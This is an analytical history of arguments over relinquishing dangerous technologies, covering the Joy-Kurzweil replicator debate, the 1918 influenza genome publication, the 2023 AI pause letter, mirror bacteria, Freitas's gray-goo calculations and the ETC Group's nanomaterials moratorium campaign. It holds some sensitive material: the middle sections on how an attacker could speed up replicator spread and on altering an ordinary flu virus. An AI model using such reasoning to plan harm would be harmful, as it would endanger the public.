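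This argument has some merit. Many countries have been able to make biological weapons, and very few people have tried to start an epidemic. However, more effort helps only if it comes in time. Antivirus companies usually learn about a new computer virus from its early victims. They study a copy, write a defence and distribute it, and the victims restore their files from backups. Kurzweil attributed the success to "incremental responses to each new challenge", without any grand design. But people killed by a replicator could not be restored from backups, and replicators as fast as those Drexler described would leave little time to study the early cases.

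The number of attacks also matters. Joy told Wired that a newspaper had counted 4,000 known viruses for Microsoft's software. A defence that stopped 99.9 per cent of them would let four through. That would be an excellent result for computer users, but four lethal replicators getting through could cause four catastrophes. Joy thought computer users had been lucky that nobody had sent round a virus that erased their disks, and said that "hope is a lousy defense". Kurzweil took the record on computer viruses as evidence of good defences, while Joy took it partly as evidence that attackers had not attempted the worst damage.

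At the 2003 hearing the political theorist Langdon Winner, who testified alongside Kurzweil, criticised the analogy. Computer viruses stay inside computer systems, he said, but the products of nanotechnology would enter human bodies and the biosphere. He thought people should prefer technologies whose consequences they can reverse. He wanted researchers to test nanotechnology's products on a small, bounded scale first, so that they would not be stuck with "a Pandora's box" if something went wrong.

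Kurzweil answered that nobody was proposing to release non-biological replicators into nature, and that the industry's ethical guidelines were meant to prevent it. This addresses the concern about responsible companies, but not about people who would release a replicator on purpose. A few minutes earlier, Kurzweil had told the same committee that intentional abuse was "much more serious" than accidents.

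Kurzweil had a better reply to Joy's objection that a nanotechnological immune system might attack the biosphere. The human immune system sometimes attacks the body too, he wrote, but nobody would choose to live without one, because most people would die within weeks. But when autoimmune disease kills someone, the human species survives because there are billions of other people. There is only one biosphere, so a planetary immune system would have to work without a fatal error the first time.

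### The 1918 influenza genome

Kurzweil restated his case in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), again separating broad from fine-grained relinquishment. An actual case came up that October, when the US government published the full genome of the 1918 influenza virus in GenBank, a public online database. Federal and university scientists had reconstructed the virus, which killed about 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. On 9 October KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil calls for 1918 flu genome to be 'un-published'* (2005) carried his demand for immediate steps to remove the genome.

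About a week later Kurzweil and Joy made the case together in the *New York Times*. *A recipe for destruction* (2005) called the publication "extremely foolish" and compared the genome to the design of an atomic bomb. They thought the genome was worse, partly because a bomb requires plutonium or enriched uranium, whereas a virus needs no rare materials. They admitted that building the virus from scratch would be difficult, but thought it would be easier to give an ordinary influenza virus the eight genes of the 1918 strain. They also wrote that a deadly and highly contagious virus might kill tens of millions of people or more, compared with perhaps a million for an atomic bomb in a modern city.

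Supporters of publication said the genome would help scientists everywhere to detect and resist future pandemics, including bird flu. *Science* had required the scientists to deposit the full sequence in GenBank before it would publish their paper. Kurzweil and Joy suggested that researchers could report useful findings, such as a mutation that might explain why the virus was so deadly, without printing the whole genome, and could share the rest with scientists who gave suitable security assurances. The two men wanted scientific organisations to make international agreements that would limit such publications, and they called for "a new Manhattan Project" to develop defences against natural and artificial viruses.

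The proposal applied fine-grained relinquishment to information. It would have allowed the research, publication of most results, and use of the genome by approved scientists, and stopped only open publication of the full sequence. It was specific enough for a journal editor to follow, but it did not say who would approve the scientists, a hard question when thousands of laboratories in many countries study influenza.

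Both men had changed their positions to reach this agreement. In 2003 Kurzweil had told Congress that people could control computer viruses because the necessary knowledge was widely available to responsible practitioners, and that attempts to restrict it would have made matters worse. By 2005 he wanted to restrict access to a genome. He could reconcile these positions by stressing the word "responsible", since approved scientists would still get the sequence. But software defences improved partly because anyone could examine a computer virus, including people no committee would have approved. Joy had argued in 2000 against relying on defensive technology, but by 2005 he was asking for a large programme to build it. He was already moving that way in 2003, when he told Wired that people should do whatever they could "to give the good guys a head start", which is very close to Kurzweil's idea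 of a race.

Kurzweil and Joy knew they were probably too late, and compared withdrawing the genome to getting horses back into a barn. When Kurzweil reprinted the article on his website in 2020, he wrote that the issue was as important as it had been 15 years earlier.

### What remained in dispute

Kurzweil maintained that he and Joy had never disagreed much. In *Promise and Peril* he wrote that they had discussed the matter in public and in private, that both believed technology "will and should progress", and that any disagreement was about the "granularity" of relinquishment. But the same article described Joy's remedy as halting the pursuit of knowledge in broad fields such as nanotechnology. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, unless Joy was more moderate in conversation than in print.

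Joy's words partly support Kurzweil's milder description. Joy wrote that all three technologies offered "untold promise", and he made exceptions such as golden rice. But because he never specified which knowledge people should stop pursuing, a reader could take him to mean a few experiments or most of molecular nanotechnology. He did not clarify this in 2003, when he told Wired that he stood by everything he had written and that the essay would have been less striking if it had included a set of solutions.

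The more lasting disagreement was about when to stop. Joy observed that in each field "a sequence of small, individually sensible advances" adds up to great power and danger. Kurzweil described the same process to Congress, saying that nanotechnology consists of hundreds of small steps, "each benign in itself". He concluded that there were grounds to stop only the last step. Joy worried that by then it would be too late, because the knowledge would already exist and only one short step would remain. Fine-grained relinquishment works badly if the last step is easy enough for one person to take in private.

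They also disagreed about markets. In a *CIO Magazine* article, reprinted in part by the Foresight Institute, Kurzweil argued for an open system of gradual progress, "in which each step is subject to market acceptance". He thought highly restrictive regulation and secret government programmes would make the dangerous applications more likely to prevail. Joy told *Wired* that markets do not deal with costs that nobody has to pay, especially catastrophes. Investors kept putting money into genomics, nanotechnology and robotics, he said, "because they don't have to pay the bill". Joy's argument is stronger, at least for disasters too large for any company to compensate. Most of the people an escaped replicator would harm are not its customers, so they could not protect themselves by refusing to buy it.

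Finally, the two disagreed about how urgent technological progress was, which no definition of a forbidden machine could settle. Joy thought clean water would do more against disease than advanced medicine, and that helping the world's poor did not need much economic growth. Kurzweil considered rapid progress a moral duty because people were suffering and dying in the meantime.

### Kurzweil on pausing AI

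Kurzweil applied much the same reasoning to AI in 2023. That March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Kurzweil (2023), in *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models*, explained why he did not sign. He found the criterion "too vague to be practical" and thought that companies or countries that agreed to pause might fall far behind those that refused. He also stressed AI's benefits in medicine, education and renewable energy.

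Kurzweil wrote that he took safety seriously and had helped to draw up ethical principles for AI at a conference at Asilomar in 2017. He believed that people could address the signatories' concerns "in a more tailored way". He was right that the criterion was vague, because "more powerful than GPT-4" has no obvious unit of measurement, but that is a reason to write a better definition, and he did not offer one. In 2000 he had named two kinds of machine that engineers should not build, but in this short letter he named no AI system or capability that developers should give up. The pause was narrower than a ban on a field, since it would have left every existing system in use and most research untouched.

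### Mirror bacteria as a test of fine-grained relinquishment

Biologists have since proposed something very close to what Kurzweil had in mind. Many of the molecules of life could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. Natural proteins are made almost entirely of left-handed building blocks, and natural DNA is right-handed. A mirror bacterium would have all of this reversed. Nobody has made one. Immune systems evolved to recognise the natural forms and might miss it, and many of the viruses and other organisms that prey on ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack it. It could then infect people, animals and plants and spread with few natural enemies.

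In December 2024, 38 scientists warned of this in the journal *Science*. They asked researchers not to try to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to support such work, unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe. They thought making one would take at least ten more years. One of the 38, the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell but changed course after studying the risks.

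The call answers several questions that Joy left open, because it names one organism and includes a condition for lifting the restriction. Scientists can go on making individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. No patient would lose a treatment and no company would have to close a factory, so Kurzweil's arguments about lives and wealth have little force against it. The rule he endorsed in 2000 would cover mirror bacteria if it applied to organisms as well as machines, since the bacteria might be able to replicate in nature.

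Even so, the call has no legal force, and funders can refuse only those who apply to them. It also does not solve Joy's problem of small steps. Chemists are learning to make larger mirror proteins, and biologists are trying to build ordinary cells from non-living parts. Both have good uses, and if both succeed, the step that the 38 scientists want everyone to give up will be much shorter.

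## Other replies to Joy and the dispute over feasibility, 2000 to 2006

Kurzweil shared Joy's fear of replicators and disagreed with him mainly about how much to give up. Other critics rejected more of the essay. Some denied that anyone could enforce relinquishment, judge a technology in advance or foresee how society would respond to it. Others doubted that anyone could build the machines. This last objection mattered most in practice, because governments were unlikely to restrict a machine they thought impossible.

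### Enforcement and justice

Max More, a philosopher who led the Extropy Institute, replied to Joy within weeks. The institute promoted transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, including ageing. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), published by the institute, he argued that six billion people would never agree to forgo technologies that promised cures, wealth and weapons. He added that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are much easier to detect than these technologies. He called relinquishment a "utopian fantasy" and thought coercion would turn it into a "frightening dystopia". Like Drexler and Kurzweil, he thought a partial ban would disarm responsible people, so he wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster.

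But a restriction does not need everyone in the world to agree to it. Governments agreed to the Chemical Weapons Convention, and their laws then bound companies that had never been keen on it. "Dystopia" might describe a regime that searches every laboratory in the world, but a country that refuses to license a few kinds of replicator needs little more coercion than it already uses for explosives.

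In *Molecular Manufacturing*, Freitas (2006) repeated a cautionary tale by Glenn Reynolds that also concerned explosives. Britain banned private experiments with explosives and rockets in 1875, and according to Reynolds, German missiles hit London as a result, instead of British missiles hitting Germany. But those missiles fell almost 70 years later, and the German state had paid for them. The British act had left the government free to build rockets. At most, the example shows that a country can lose expertise by banning amateurs.

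More's other objection was moral. He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which even a small chance of eternal damnation makes it prudent to believe in God. Relinquishment looks similarly prudent only if it does little harm and is likely to work. More put its chance of working at practically zero, and he counted among its harms the deaths of everyone whose disease the new technologies might have cured. He called ageing and death the "serial extinction of humanity". Even if relinquishment did improve the odds of survival, he wrote, it might not be right for people who valued knowledge and progress above mere survival.

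A person can reasonably take that risk with his own life, but More was choosing for everyone. Six billion people had not agreed to relinquishment, but they had not agreed to the risk either. When people die of old age, others survive them and may find a cure, but after an extinction nobody would be left to find one.

### Judging a technology in advance

Michael Dertouzos questioned whether people can tell where a technology is heading. In MIT Technology Review's *Not By Reason Alone* (2000), the column that started his exchange with Kurzweil, he gave two examples from computing. Engineers built time-shared computers in 1963 to spread the cost of a $2 million processor. The US defence research agency started the Arpanet, a forerunner of the internet, so that its contractors could share machines instead of each buying one. But both projects succeeded because they let people share information.

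Dertouzos thought that even hindsight was little help in judging a technology, since people still could not say whether cars had been good for society on balance. He wanted research to continue until the fears were based on more than imagination, with everyone ready to stop "when danger is imminent".

His examples show that a ban may sacrifice benefits that nobody can yet list, but they are weaker evidence about dangers, some of which people have foreseen quite well. Einstein warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons in 1939, six years before anyone exploded one. Kurzweil replied to Dertouzos that nobody has to predict every use of biotechnology to see the danger of letting every college laboratory make new pathogens. Stopping when danger is imminent also requires somebody to recognise that it is imminent, which is the kind of judgement Dertouzos thought people make badly.

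In the same exchange, Dertouzos compared technology to an axe, which people can use to build a house or behead an enemy. He expected the ratio of good to evil uses to stay fairly constant, because the ratio of good to evil people does. Joy could have accepted this and still worried, since the same few evil people could do far more harm with a replicator than with an axe.

### Society as a brake

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, had worked alongside Drexler and Merkle at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) argued that Joy had "tunnel vision" because he considered technology but not the people who would regulate it, protest against it or refuse to buy it.

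Brown and Duguid's main example was nuclear power. In the 1950s, enthusiasts expected a small reactor in every home, and pessimists expected an apocalypse. Neither group allowed for the protesters, regulators, treaties and worried neighbours that greatly slowed the industry. In *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), they added that experts in 1974 had predicted about 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century, but there were about 100. Genetically modified crops had met similar resistance. Aventis earned less than $1 million from licensing StarLink, an engineered maize, then faced costs of hundreds of millions of dollars when the maize contaminated other crops.

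Joy could have used both examples himself, because they show people successfully restricting a technology. Brown and Duguid partly conceded this, writing that Thomas Malthus and H. G. Wells had helped prevent disasters by warning of them, and that Joy was now doing the same. They complained that he saw the danger clearly but could not see any controls.

The controls they described may not work on replicators, though. People living near a reactor can see it and object, and shoppers can refuse to buy modified food. Accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl also did much to turn the public against nuclear power, but people might not survive a replicator accident to learn from it.

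Brown and Duguid argued more specifically that people could control self-replicating machines by controlling their environments. Every replicator depends on its surroundings, and people can change those surroundings, as they did when they fought disease with better sanitation. The first artificial replicators would be fragile and would need specially prepared environments. This argument is persuasive for early nanomachines but less so for engineered viruses, which would start with the hardiness of natural ones.

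They also accused Joy of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if every step after the first were trivial. They noted that Drexler and Merkle had simulated molecular machines on computers, but that nobody had worked out in detail how to get from simulations to practical systems. That caution has held up well, but they were too cautious about AI. In 2001 they thought computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with the linguistic competence of a five-year-old, yet by 2026 people were holding long conversations with computers every day.

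George Gilder, a writer on technology and economics, and Richard Vigilante treated runaway nanobots as far-fetched in *Stop everything... It's techno-horror!*, an article for *The American Spectator* in March 2001. They worried more about the political control of research that such fears might encourage. But bacteria are already self-replicating molecular machines, so the basic idea is not absurd, even if nobody can build an artificial version that lives on whatever it finds. And if the machine is impossible, a narrow ban on it would do almost no harm unless officials stretched it to cover neighbouring research.

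### Freitas's calculation

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), the Zyvex scientist Robert Freitas calculated how fast replicators could turn the living world into copies of themselves, and whether anyone would notice in time.

Freitas started with the smallest machine he thought could turn living matter into copies of itself. It would have about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds, ten times as fast as Drexler's replicator. All life on Earth weighs about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms and contains enough carbon for roughly 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of replicators. Starting from one machine, the number of replicators would have to double about 109 times to reach that mass, which would take about three hours. Freitas's own figure was about two hours, because he assumed that each new part would start work before its machine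 was complete.

Replicators would also need time to spread. Drifting on the wind at 10 metres per second, they would take about a month to cover the Earth from one starting point. An attacker who released them at a million evenly spaced points could cut this to 40 minutes, so distance offers little protection against a deliberate attack.

Heat is a more serious limit. Freitas used Drexler's estimate that building a kilogram of product this way would give off about 100 megajoules. For the whole biomass, that comes to 5 × 10²³ joules. An Earth 4°C warmer than normal could radiate about 10¹⁶ extra watts into space, or roughly 6 per cent of the power it receives from the Sun. Replicators that kept within this limit would need about 5 × 10⁷ seconds (5 × 10²³ ÷ 10¹⁶), or roughly 20 months, to convert the biomass.

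Faster replicators would run hotter. The last doubling alone would have to take about 12 days to keep the Earth below the boiling point of water. At anything close to the three-hour schedule, the replicators would burn the plants and animals they fed on.

Freitas concluded that people who were watching would have time to respond. In one of his examples, the replicators reach a limit of about 19°C of warming after consuming only 0.001 per cent of the biomass, and need another seven months to consume the rest. Slower replicators could stay cool enough to avoid detection by heat, but would take many years, and new plant growth might replace some of what they ate.

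This reassurance depends on replicators wasting a lot of energy. Drexler thought replicators might in theory need only 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, and the last doubling could then take about 1,000 seconds without producing enough heat to boil anything. Freitas knew of no design that came close to that.

He also described a case with much less warning, in which airborne replicators might build themselves almost entirely from gases in the air and run on sunlight. By his calculation, they could go from blocking 1 per cent of sunlight, which existing instruments could detect, to covering the whole sky in about three and a half hours. As a defence, he proposed a worldwide net of very thin fibres, carried by defensive nanorobots from a million sites. The net would take about 24 hours to sweep the atmosphere once. Better dust monitors might give earlier warning, and he thought faster filters were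 possible. Even so, the defenders would need their machines ready before the attack.

Protecting everything else would take even more machines. Freitas estimated that defenders would need 10²¹ nanorobots, with a total volume of about 1,000 cubic metres, to inspect every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year. Joy replied later in 2000 that such a shield seemed "so outlandishly dangerous" that he could not imagine anyone trying to deploy it.

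### Freitas's moratorium

Freitas also proposed an immediate international moratorium on "artificial life" experiments in non-biological hardware, by which he meant autonomous machines that forage for materials and copy themselves. Biologists could continue their work under the NIH guidelines. Software simulations could also continue, because he considered them essential preparation. He also wanted satellite monitoring for unexplained hot spots and a long-term research programme on defences.

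Freitas's proposal was much more specific than anything in Joy's essay. It would also have required little sacrifice, because nobody was close to building such a machine and engineers could use a broadcast architecture instead. But Freitas did not say who would run the moratorium or what would end it. His satellites might detect escaped replicators, but they could not detect the laboratory experiments that the moratorium was meant to stop.

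By 2006 Freitas was calling for "a carefully targeted moratorium or outright legal ban" on the most dangerous systems, backed by national and international sanctions. He compared this to the rules on pyrotechnics, under which anyone can buy a highway flare but only military specialists can get high-yield plastic explosives. One case in his notes suggests that such a ban need not hold back useful work for long. US authorities prohibited the use of genetically engineered microbes outside sealed laboratories, which set back efforts to clean up oil with bacteria. Within a few years, scientists developed better oil-eating bacteria without genetic engineering.

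### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Freitas assumed in his calculation that somebody could build a replicator, but the chemist Richard Smalley thought this was impossible. Smalley had shared a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering a football-shaped carbon molecule. He was a leading advocate of federal funding for nanotechnology, so policymakers in Washington took his opinion seriously.

In *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (*Scientific American*, September 2001), Smalley first showed that a single assembler, or nanobot, would be too slow to be useful. If it placed a billion atoms per second, it would need about 19 million years to make 30 grams of material (6 × 10²³ atoms ÷ 10⁹ per second = 6 × 10¹⁴ seconds). A useful number of nanobots would therefore have to come from self-replication.

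Smalley then gave two reasons why such a machine could not work. In a chemical reaction, between five and 15 atoms near the site move together in a space about a nanometre across. He argued that a nanobot would need a separate arm to control each atom, and that the arms would be too fat to fit because they are also made of atoms. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonds to the tip of an arm may not let go in the right place.

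Drexler replied in 2001, with several colleagues, and again in an open letter to Smalley in April 2003, that he had never proposed such fingers. In his design, one arm brings a reactive molecule to a chosen spot, and the nearby atoms rearrange as they do in any reaction. The molecule leaves the arm if it bonds more strongly to the product. He pointed out that ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins, already do precise chemistry without a finger for every atom.

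*Chemical & Engineering News* published an exchange between Smalley and Drexler in December 2003. Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but said that enzymes need water. He argued that a water-based nanobot could not make steel or silicon crystals, and he did not believe that a machine working without water could make molecules react as intended just by pushing them together. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Computer-controlled arms and conveyors would keep reactive molecules apart until they were in the right position.

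Smalley's argument about fingers works only against a machine that needs a finger for every atom, and he weakened it by accepting that enzymes can do precise chemistry. But Drexler's case rested on calculations, with very little experimental evidence. In 1999 Hyojune Lee and Wilson Ho had used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to bond a carbon monoxide molecule to an iron atom. They worked in a vacuum, not far above absolute zero, whereas a factory would have to make billions of bonds reliably.

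Smalley's position was also less reassuring than it sounded, because a self-copying nanomachine that had to use enzymes and water would be much like a bacterium, and biologists could already alter bacteria. Smalley worried more about the fear of such machines than about the machines themselves. After speaking to school pupils in Texas, he read 30 of their essays and found that nearly half assumed self-replicating nanobots were possible. He accused Drexler and his associates of scaring children.

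### Manufacturing without free-living replicators

Drexler and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology wrote *Safe exponential manufacturing* (2004), which set out Drexler's newer view that manufacturers do not need free-living replicators.

Smalley was right that one tiny machine would be far too slow, so a manufacturer would need an enormous number of them. But Phoenix and Drexler thought these machines could stay fixed inside a factory. The factory could even make parts for another factory, so production could still grow exponentially. In passages Freitas quoted in 2006, they wrote that such systems need not be able to move about, use natural resources or mutate.

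Freitas and Merkle reproduced the Center's list of the abilities gray goo would need in one tiny package. It would have to move around, protect itself with a shell, carry its own blueprints and computers, break down whatever chemicals it found, and build copies of itself. A device inside a factory needs only the last of these. Like Drexler, the Center ruled out an accident, which is too confident about a technology nobody has built. But it warned that blackmailers or irresponsible hobbyists might make gray goo deliberately.

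Phoenix and Drexler therefore supported a ban, writing that building anything like a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine "can and should be prohibited". In 1986 Drexler had objected that no natural line separated dangerous research from useful research. By 2004 he could single out one kind of machine to prohibit, because he no longer thought useful manufacturing required it. The ban would not stop someone from using a factory to make weapons, which they considered a greater danger and a matter for arms control.

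### What officials did with the dispute

Officials now had two reasons to stop thinking about replicators, because Smalley had told them that replicators were impossible to build and Drexler had told them that nobody needed one. A ban would be pointless if Smalley was right, but if replicators were possible and unnecessary, it would sacrifice little of use and be worth having. No government adopted the ban that Freitas, Phoenix and Drexler had all supported.

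The US Congress asked for studies instead. The nanotechnology research act that President George W. Bush signed in December 2003 kept the House's request for advice on whether self-replicating machines needed standards. The House had also requested a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible, but the final law replaced this with a study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves without a mechanical arm to place them. Chemists were already using self-assembly.

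The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, replied in *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review of the federal nanotechnology programme. Its committee considered Drexler's proposals despite the wording of the law and sided with neither man. It found that scientists could calculate the speed, error rate and efficiency of the manufacturing Drexler proposed in theory, but not yet predict them reliably. It recommended funding researchers who could link theory to experiments.

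This was a reasonable judgement of the evidence, but it did not help regulators, who could hardly write safety standards for a machine whose basic performance nobody could predict. On safety, the committee concentrated on nanomaterials, which companies were already selling and toxicologists could test on animals.

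## The campaign for a nanotechnology moratorium and the rules adopted instead, 2002 to 2026

Four years before the National Research Council reported, the ETC Group, a campaigning organisation in Winnipeg, Canada, raised the same concern about nanomaterials. It had spent most of the previous 20 years on biotechnology and its effects on farmers in poor countries. The group went much further than the council and wanted governments to keep new nanomaterials off the market until somebody had assessed them. No government agreed to a general halt, but legislators and regulators later wrote binding rules that met parts of the demand.

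### What the ETC Group asked for

Accounts of what the campaign demanded differ, partly because the demand changed. The ETC Group's *No Small Matter!*, an eight-page bulletin released in July 2002, called for "an immediate moratorium on commercial production of new nanomaterials". The group wanted heads of state to declare the moratorium at a United Nations summit in Johannesburg a few weeks later. The bulletin did not ask laboratories to stop. It did not define "new", so a manufacturer of zinc oxide powder for sunscreens could not have told whether the moratorium applied to it.

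The ETC Group's *The Big Down* (January 2003) repeated this demand and added a stricter one, that molecular manufacturing "must not proceed—even in the laboratory" without broad public understanding and assessment. The stricter demand would have stopped very little, because the group's list of companies named only one, Zyvex, that worked only on molecular manufacturing.

In April 2003, the ETC Group's *No Small Matter II* called for a halt to the laboratory use of synthetic nanoparticles until scientists had agreed on "best practices" for protecting workers and governments had adopted them. The group said the halt "need not be long-lasting" and that governments should also consider extending it to products that bring nanoparticles into contact with people's skin, lungs or digestive systems. It claimed that it had been asking for a laboratory halt since 2002, but its 2002 bulletin contains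 no such request. According to GMWatch's *New report after GM food here comes nano food* (2004), by November 2004 the group was again describing its 2002 call as one about commercial materials, and it wanted foods containing manufactured nanoparticles withdrawn.

Critics attributed demands to the group that it had not made. In *Shutdown of nanotech irresponsible and dangerous, says CRN* (2003), the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology replied to *The Big Down* as if it had proposed to halt all nanotechnology research and development. *The Smaller the Better*, a hostile article in *Reason* magazine, said the proposed commercial halt would last five years, a term that none of the group's three texts mentions.

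The laboratory halt had the clearest condition for ending, since people can tell whether governments have adopted a set of safety practices. The ban on molecular manufacturing had the vaguest, because it would last until society understood the technology well enough, and nobody could say when that would be or who would decide. In *The Big Down* the group wrote that people need "a full human generation" to comprehend what a new technology will do. By that estimate, a ban imposed in 2003 might still be in force in 2026.

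Pat Mooney, the group's executive director, was more flexible in conversation, telling Semiconductor Digest (2003) that the moratorium could be short if scientists agreed on safety protocols and government oversight. His priority was an International Convention for the Evaluation of New Technologies, a treaty under which governments would assess the social and economic effects of every major new technology as well as its safety. Toxicity tests alone could not settle the group's objections, because much of *The Big Down* is about who would own nanotechnology, and it argues that earlier industrial revolutions at first made the poor poorer. Times Higher Education's *First large scale release of nanotechnology product into the environment provokes concern* reported that the group hoped to put a draft treaty to the United Nations in 2004, but governments never adopted one.

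### The evidence on toxicity

The scientific case started from surface area. Grinding a gram of material from particles one micrometre wide into particles ten nanometres wide gives it 100 times as much surface, because there are a million times as many particles (100³), each with a ten-thousandth of the surface (1/100²). Chemical reactions happen at surfaces, which is why manufacturers want tiny particles in catalysts and why the same particles might do more damage in a lung.

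In 2002 the group relied mainly on researchers from Rice University who had spoken at a meeting of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that March. The engineer Mark Wiesner reported that nanoparticles had accumulated in the livers of laboratory animals and that living cells had absorbed them. He said the particles could enter the food chain if bacteria absorbed them too. His colleague Jennifer West thought blood proteins might change shape when they stuck to a nanoparticle, which might cause clotting. These findings showed that the particles could get into the body, but not that they did any harm.

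The ETC Group cited an experiment by the immunologist Silvana Fiorito. She found that cells produced nitric oxide, a sign of an immune response, when exposed to a speck of graphite a micrometre wide, but not when exposed to carbon nanotubes or to fullerenes, the football-shaped molecules that Richard Smalley helped discover. The group took this to mean that dangerous particles could get past the body's defences, but the cells might also not have reacted because the particles were harmless.

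Carbon nanotubes caused the most concern because they are long and thin, like asbestos fibres. Wiesner thought they were not much of a threat at the time, since they clumped together, but chemists were working on ways to separate them. By April 2003 the group could compare three studies, and they disagreed:

- Researchers at the University of Warsaw found no measurable inflammation in guinea pigs' lungs after four weeks.
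- A NASA team found that nanotubes were more toxic than quartz dust, which causes the lung disease silicosis.
- A team at the chemical company DuPont found that they were less toxic than quartz and that the harm appeared to lessen after two months.

All three teams had put nanotubes directly into the animals' airways. The NASA and DuPont researchers acknowledged that letting animals inhale them would have been a better test, but nanotubes then cost up to $750 a gram. The ETC Group pointed out that none of the studies had looked at organs other than the lungs or at effects after 90 days. The short follow-up is a serious gap in a comparison with asbestos, which typically causes cancer decades after exposure.

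The group's best argument concerned titanium dioxide, a white pigment that becomes transparent when its particles are small enough. Sunscreen makers liked the transparent form because it did not leave skin white. In 1997 scientists from Oxford and Montreal had extracted such particles from ordinary sunscreens and found that they damaged the DNA of human cells. The outer layer of dead skin might keep the particles away from living cells, and some manufacturers coated them to prevent the damaging reaction. But the US Food and Drug Administration had decided that the small particles were not a new ingredient, and a European advisory committee had approved titanium dioxide "irrespective of particle size". Even without proof of harm, the group could object that regulators were exempting the material from new tests because its formula was the same, although companies were selling it because it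 behaved differently.

It had weaker support from a literature review that it commissioned from the toxicologist Vyvyan Howard. He concluded that a particle's size seemed to matter considerably more to its toxicity than what it was made of. Reason magazine noted that many of the 27 studies Howard reviewed were about air pollution, and that he also campaigned against genetically modified crops.

Later research supported some of these fears but not others. In 2008 a team led from Edinburgh injected nanotubes into the abdomens of mice. Long, straight nanotubes caused inflammation and scarring similar to that caused by long asbestos fibres, while short or tangled ones did not. In 2014 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified one type of multi-walled nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans, but found too little evidence to classify the others. For titanium dioxide dust, a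 US Army review had recommended that the exposure limit for ultrafine particles be at most one-eighth of the limit for larger ones. In 2011 the US institute for occupational safety also recommended a limit one-eighth as high for ultrafine particles, at 0.3 milligrams per cubic metre of air compared with 2.4 for larger ones. Skin kept particles out better than the campaign had feared, and a European scientific committee accepted the small particles in sunscreens but not in sprays that people might inhale.

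The warnings about breathing in nanomaterials were therefore reasonable. But nanotubes of the same substance have different effects depending on their length and shape, so "nanomaterials" is a poor category for a single ban.

### The replies

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology opposed the moratorium even though it took the dangers of molecular manufacturing seriously. Its president, Mike Treder, agreed with many of the ETC Group's points, including that the benefits should reach every part of world society. But the Center argued that a global shutdown of molecular nanotechnology would push the work underground and could create a dangerous black market. It also thought regulators should handle nanomaterials and molecular nanotechnology separately.

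The last point was right, and the Center should have followed it. A black market in assemblers is conceivable, but people seem unlikely to smuggle unapproved sunscreen powder. The Center also said it was too early to recommend specific actions on molecular nanotechnology. A year later Chris Phoenix, its director of research, joined Drexler in supporting a ban on dangerous self-replicating machines.

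Glenn Reynolds, who had helped write the Foresight Guidelines, compared a moratorium on molecular manufacturing to one on faster-than-light travel, because nobody was doing either. By that reasoning, a ban in 2003 would have achieved nothing and disrupted almost no research. Reynolds told Semiconductor Digest that regulators should judge nanomaterials by their characteristics, not by how people make them.

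Scientists and manufacturers mostly attacked the group's evidence. Ken Lyon of Altair Nanomaterials, which made titanium dioxide particles, told Semiconductor Digest (2002) that the group was using scare methods without the science to support them. Kevin Ausman, who ran the Rice University centre where Wiesner and West worked, said the group had quoted its researchers out of context. He saw a "leap in logic" in the argument that materials with unusual properties must have unusual effects on living things. A particle's colour or conductivity, for example, need not affect what it does in a cell.

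Ausman was right about colour, but chemical reactivity is also one of the unusual properties, and it can matter a great deal in a cell. The complaint about context is also only partly fair, because *No Small Matter!* included Wiesner's reassurance that nanotubes clump together.

He also made two practical objections. The first was that nobody yet knew which nanomaterials would become important, so if developers had to wait for studies of every possible one, they would never develop any. The second was that scientists would become less willing to do early safety research if activists responded to it by demanding a moratorium. The second objection deserves more attention than it got, because Ausman's colleagues had volunteered their doubts before anyone required them to, and then saw those doubts used in a campaign against their field.

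Critics also said that a moratorium on using nanoparticles in laboratories would prevent laboratories from testing them. The ETC Group answered that researchers could quickly agree on "best practices" for safety. That answer holds if the practices are gloves, fume hoods and careful record-keeping, which laboratories can adopt without a long toxicity study. The group said that some laboratories had no safety rules for nanoparticles, while at least one handled them as carefully as HIV.

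Pat Collins of Hyperion Catalysis, which mixed nanotubes into plastic for cars, told Reason that his company had looked for loose nanotubes after sanding and grinding the plastic and had never found any. That is good evidence about car panels, but much weaker evidence about the workers who pour the powder into the mixing machine or about creams that people rub on their skin. Paul Burrows, who managed nanoscience at a US government laboratory, wanted people to treat nanoparticles like any other chemical but said he "wouldn't eat them", though the food company Kraft was already researching their use in food.

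The two sides disagreed about how much the United States was spending on safety. Vicki Colvin, the Rice centre's director, estimated that only $500,000 had gone on studying health and environmental risks. Mihail Roco, who led the federal nanotechnology programme, put spending on environmental and social issues at about $50 million. The ETC Group's figure was 2.9 per cent of a $710 million budget, or about $21 million. The estimates covered different kinds of work. The ETC Group's, for example, included research on using nanotechnology to clean up pollution, which does not test whether nanotubes are toxic.

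The campaign found allies. Douglas Parr, chief scientist of Greenpeace UK, wanted a moratorium on nanoparticles until scientists understood the hazards, though he stressed that this was not a ban. As late as 2008, the farmers' organisation SEARICE was urging its government to halt research and sales until there were laboratory protocols and regulations, according to PCIJ (2008), a Philippine centre for investigative journalism.

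### The answers from Washington and London

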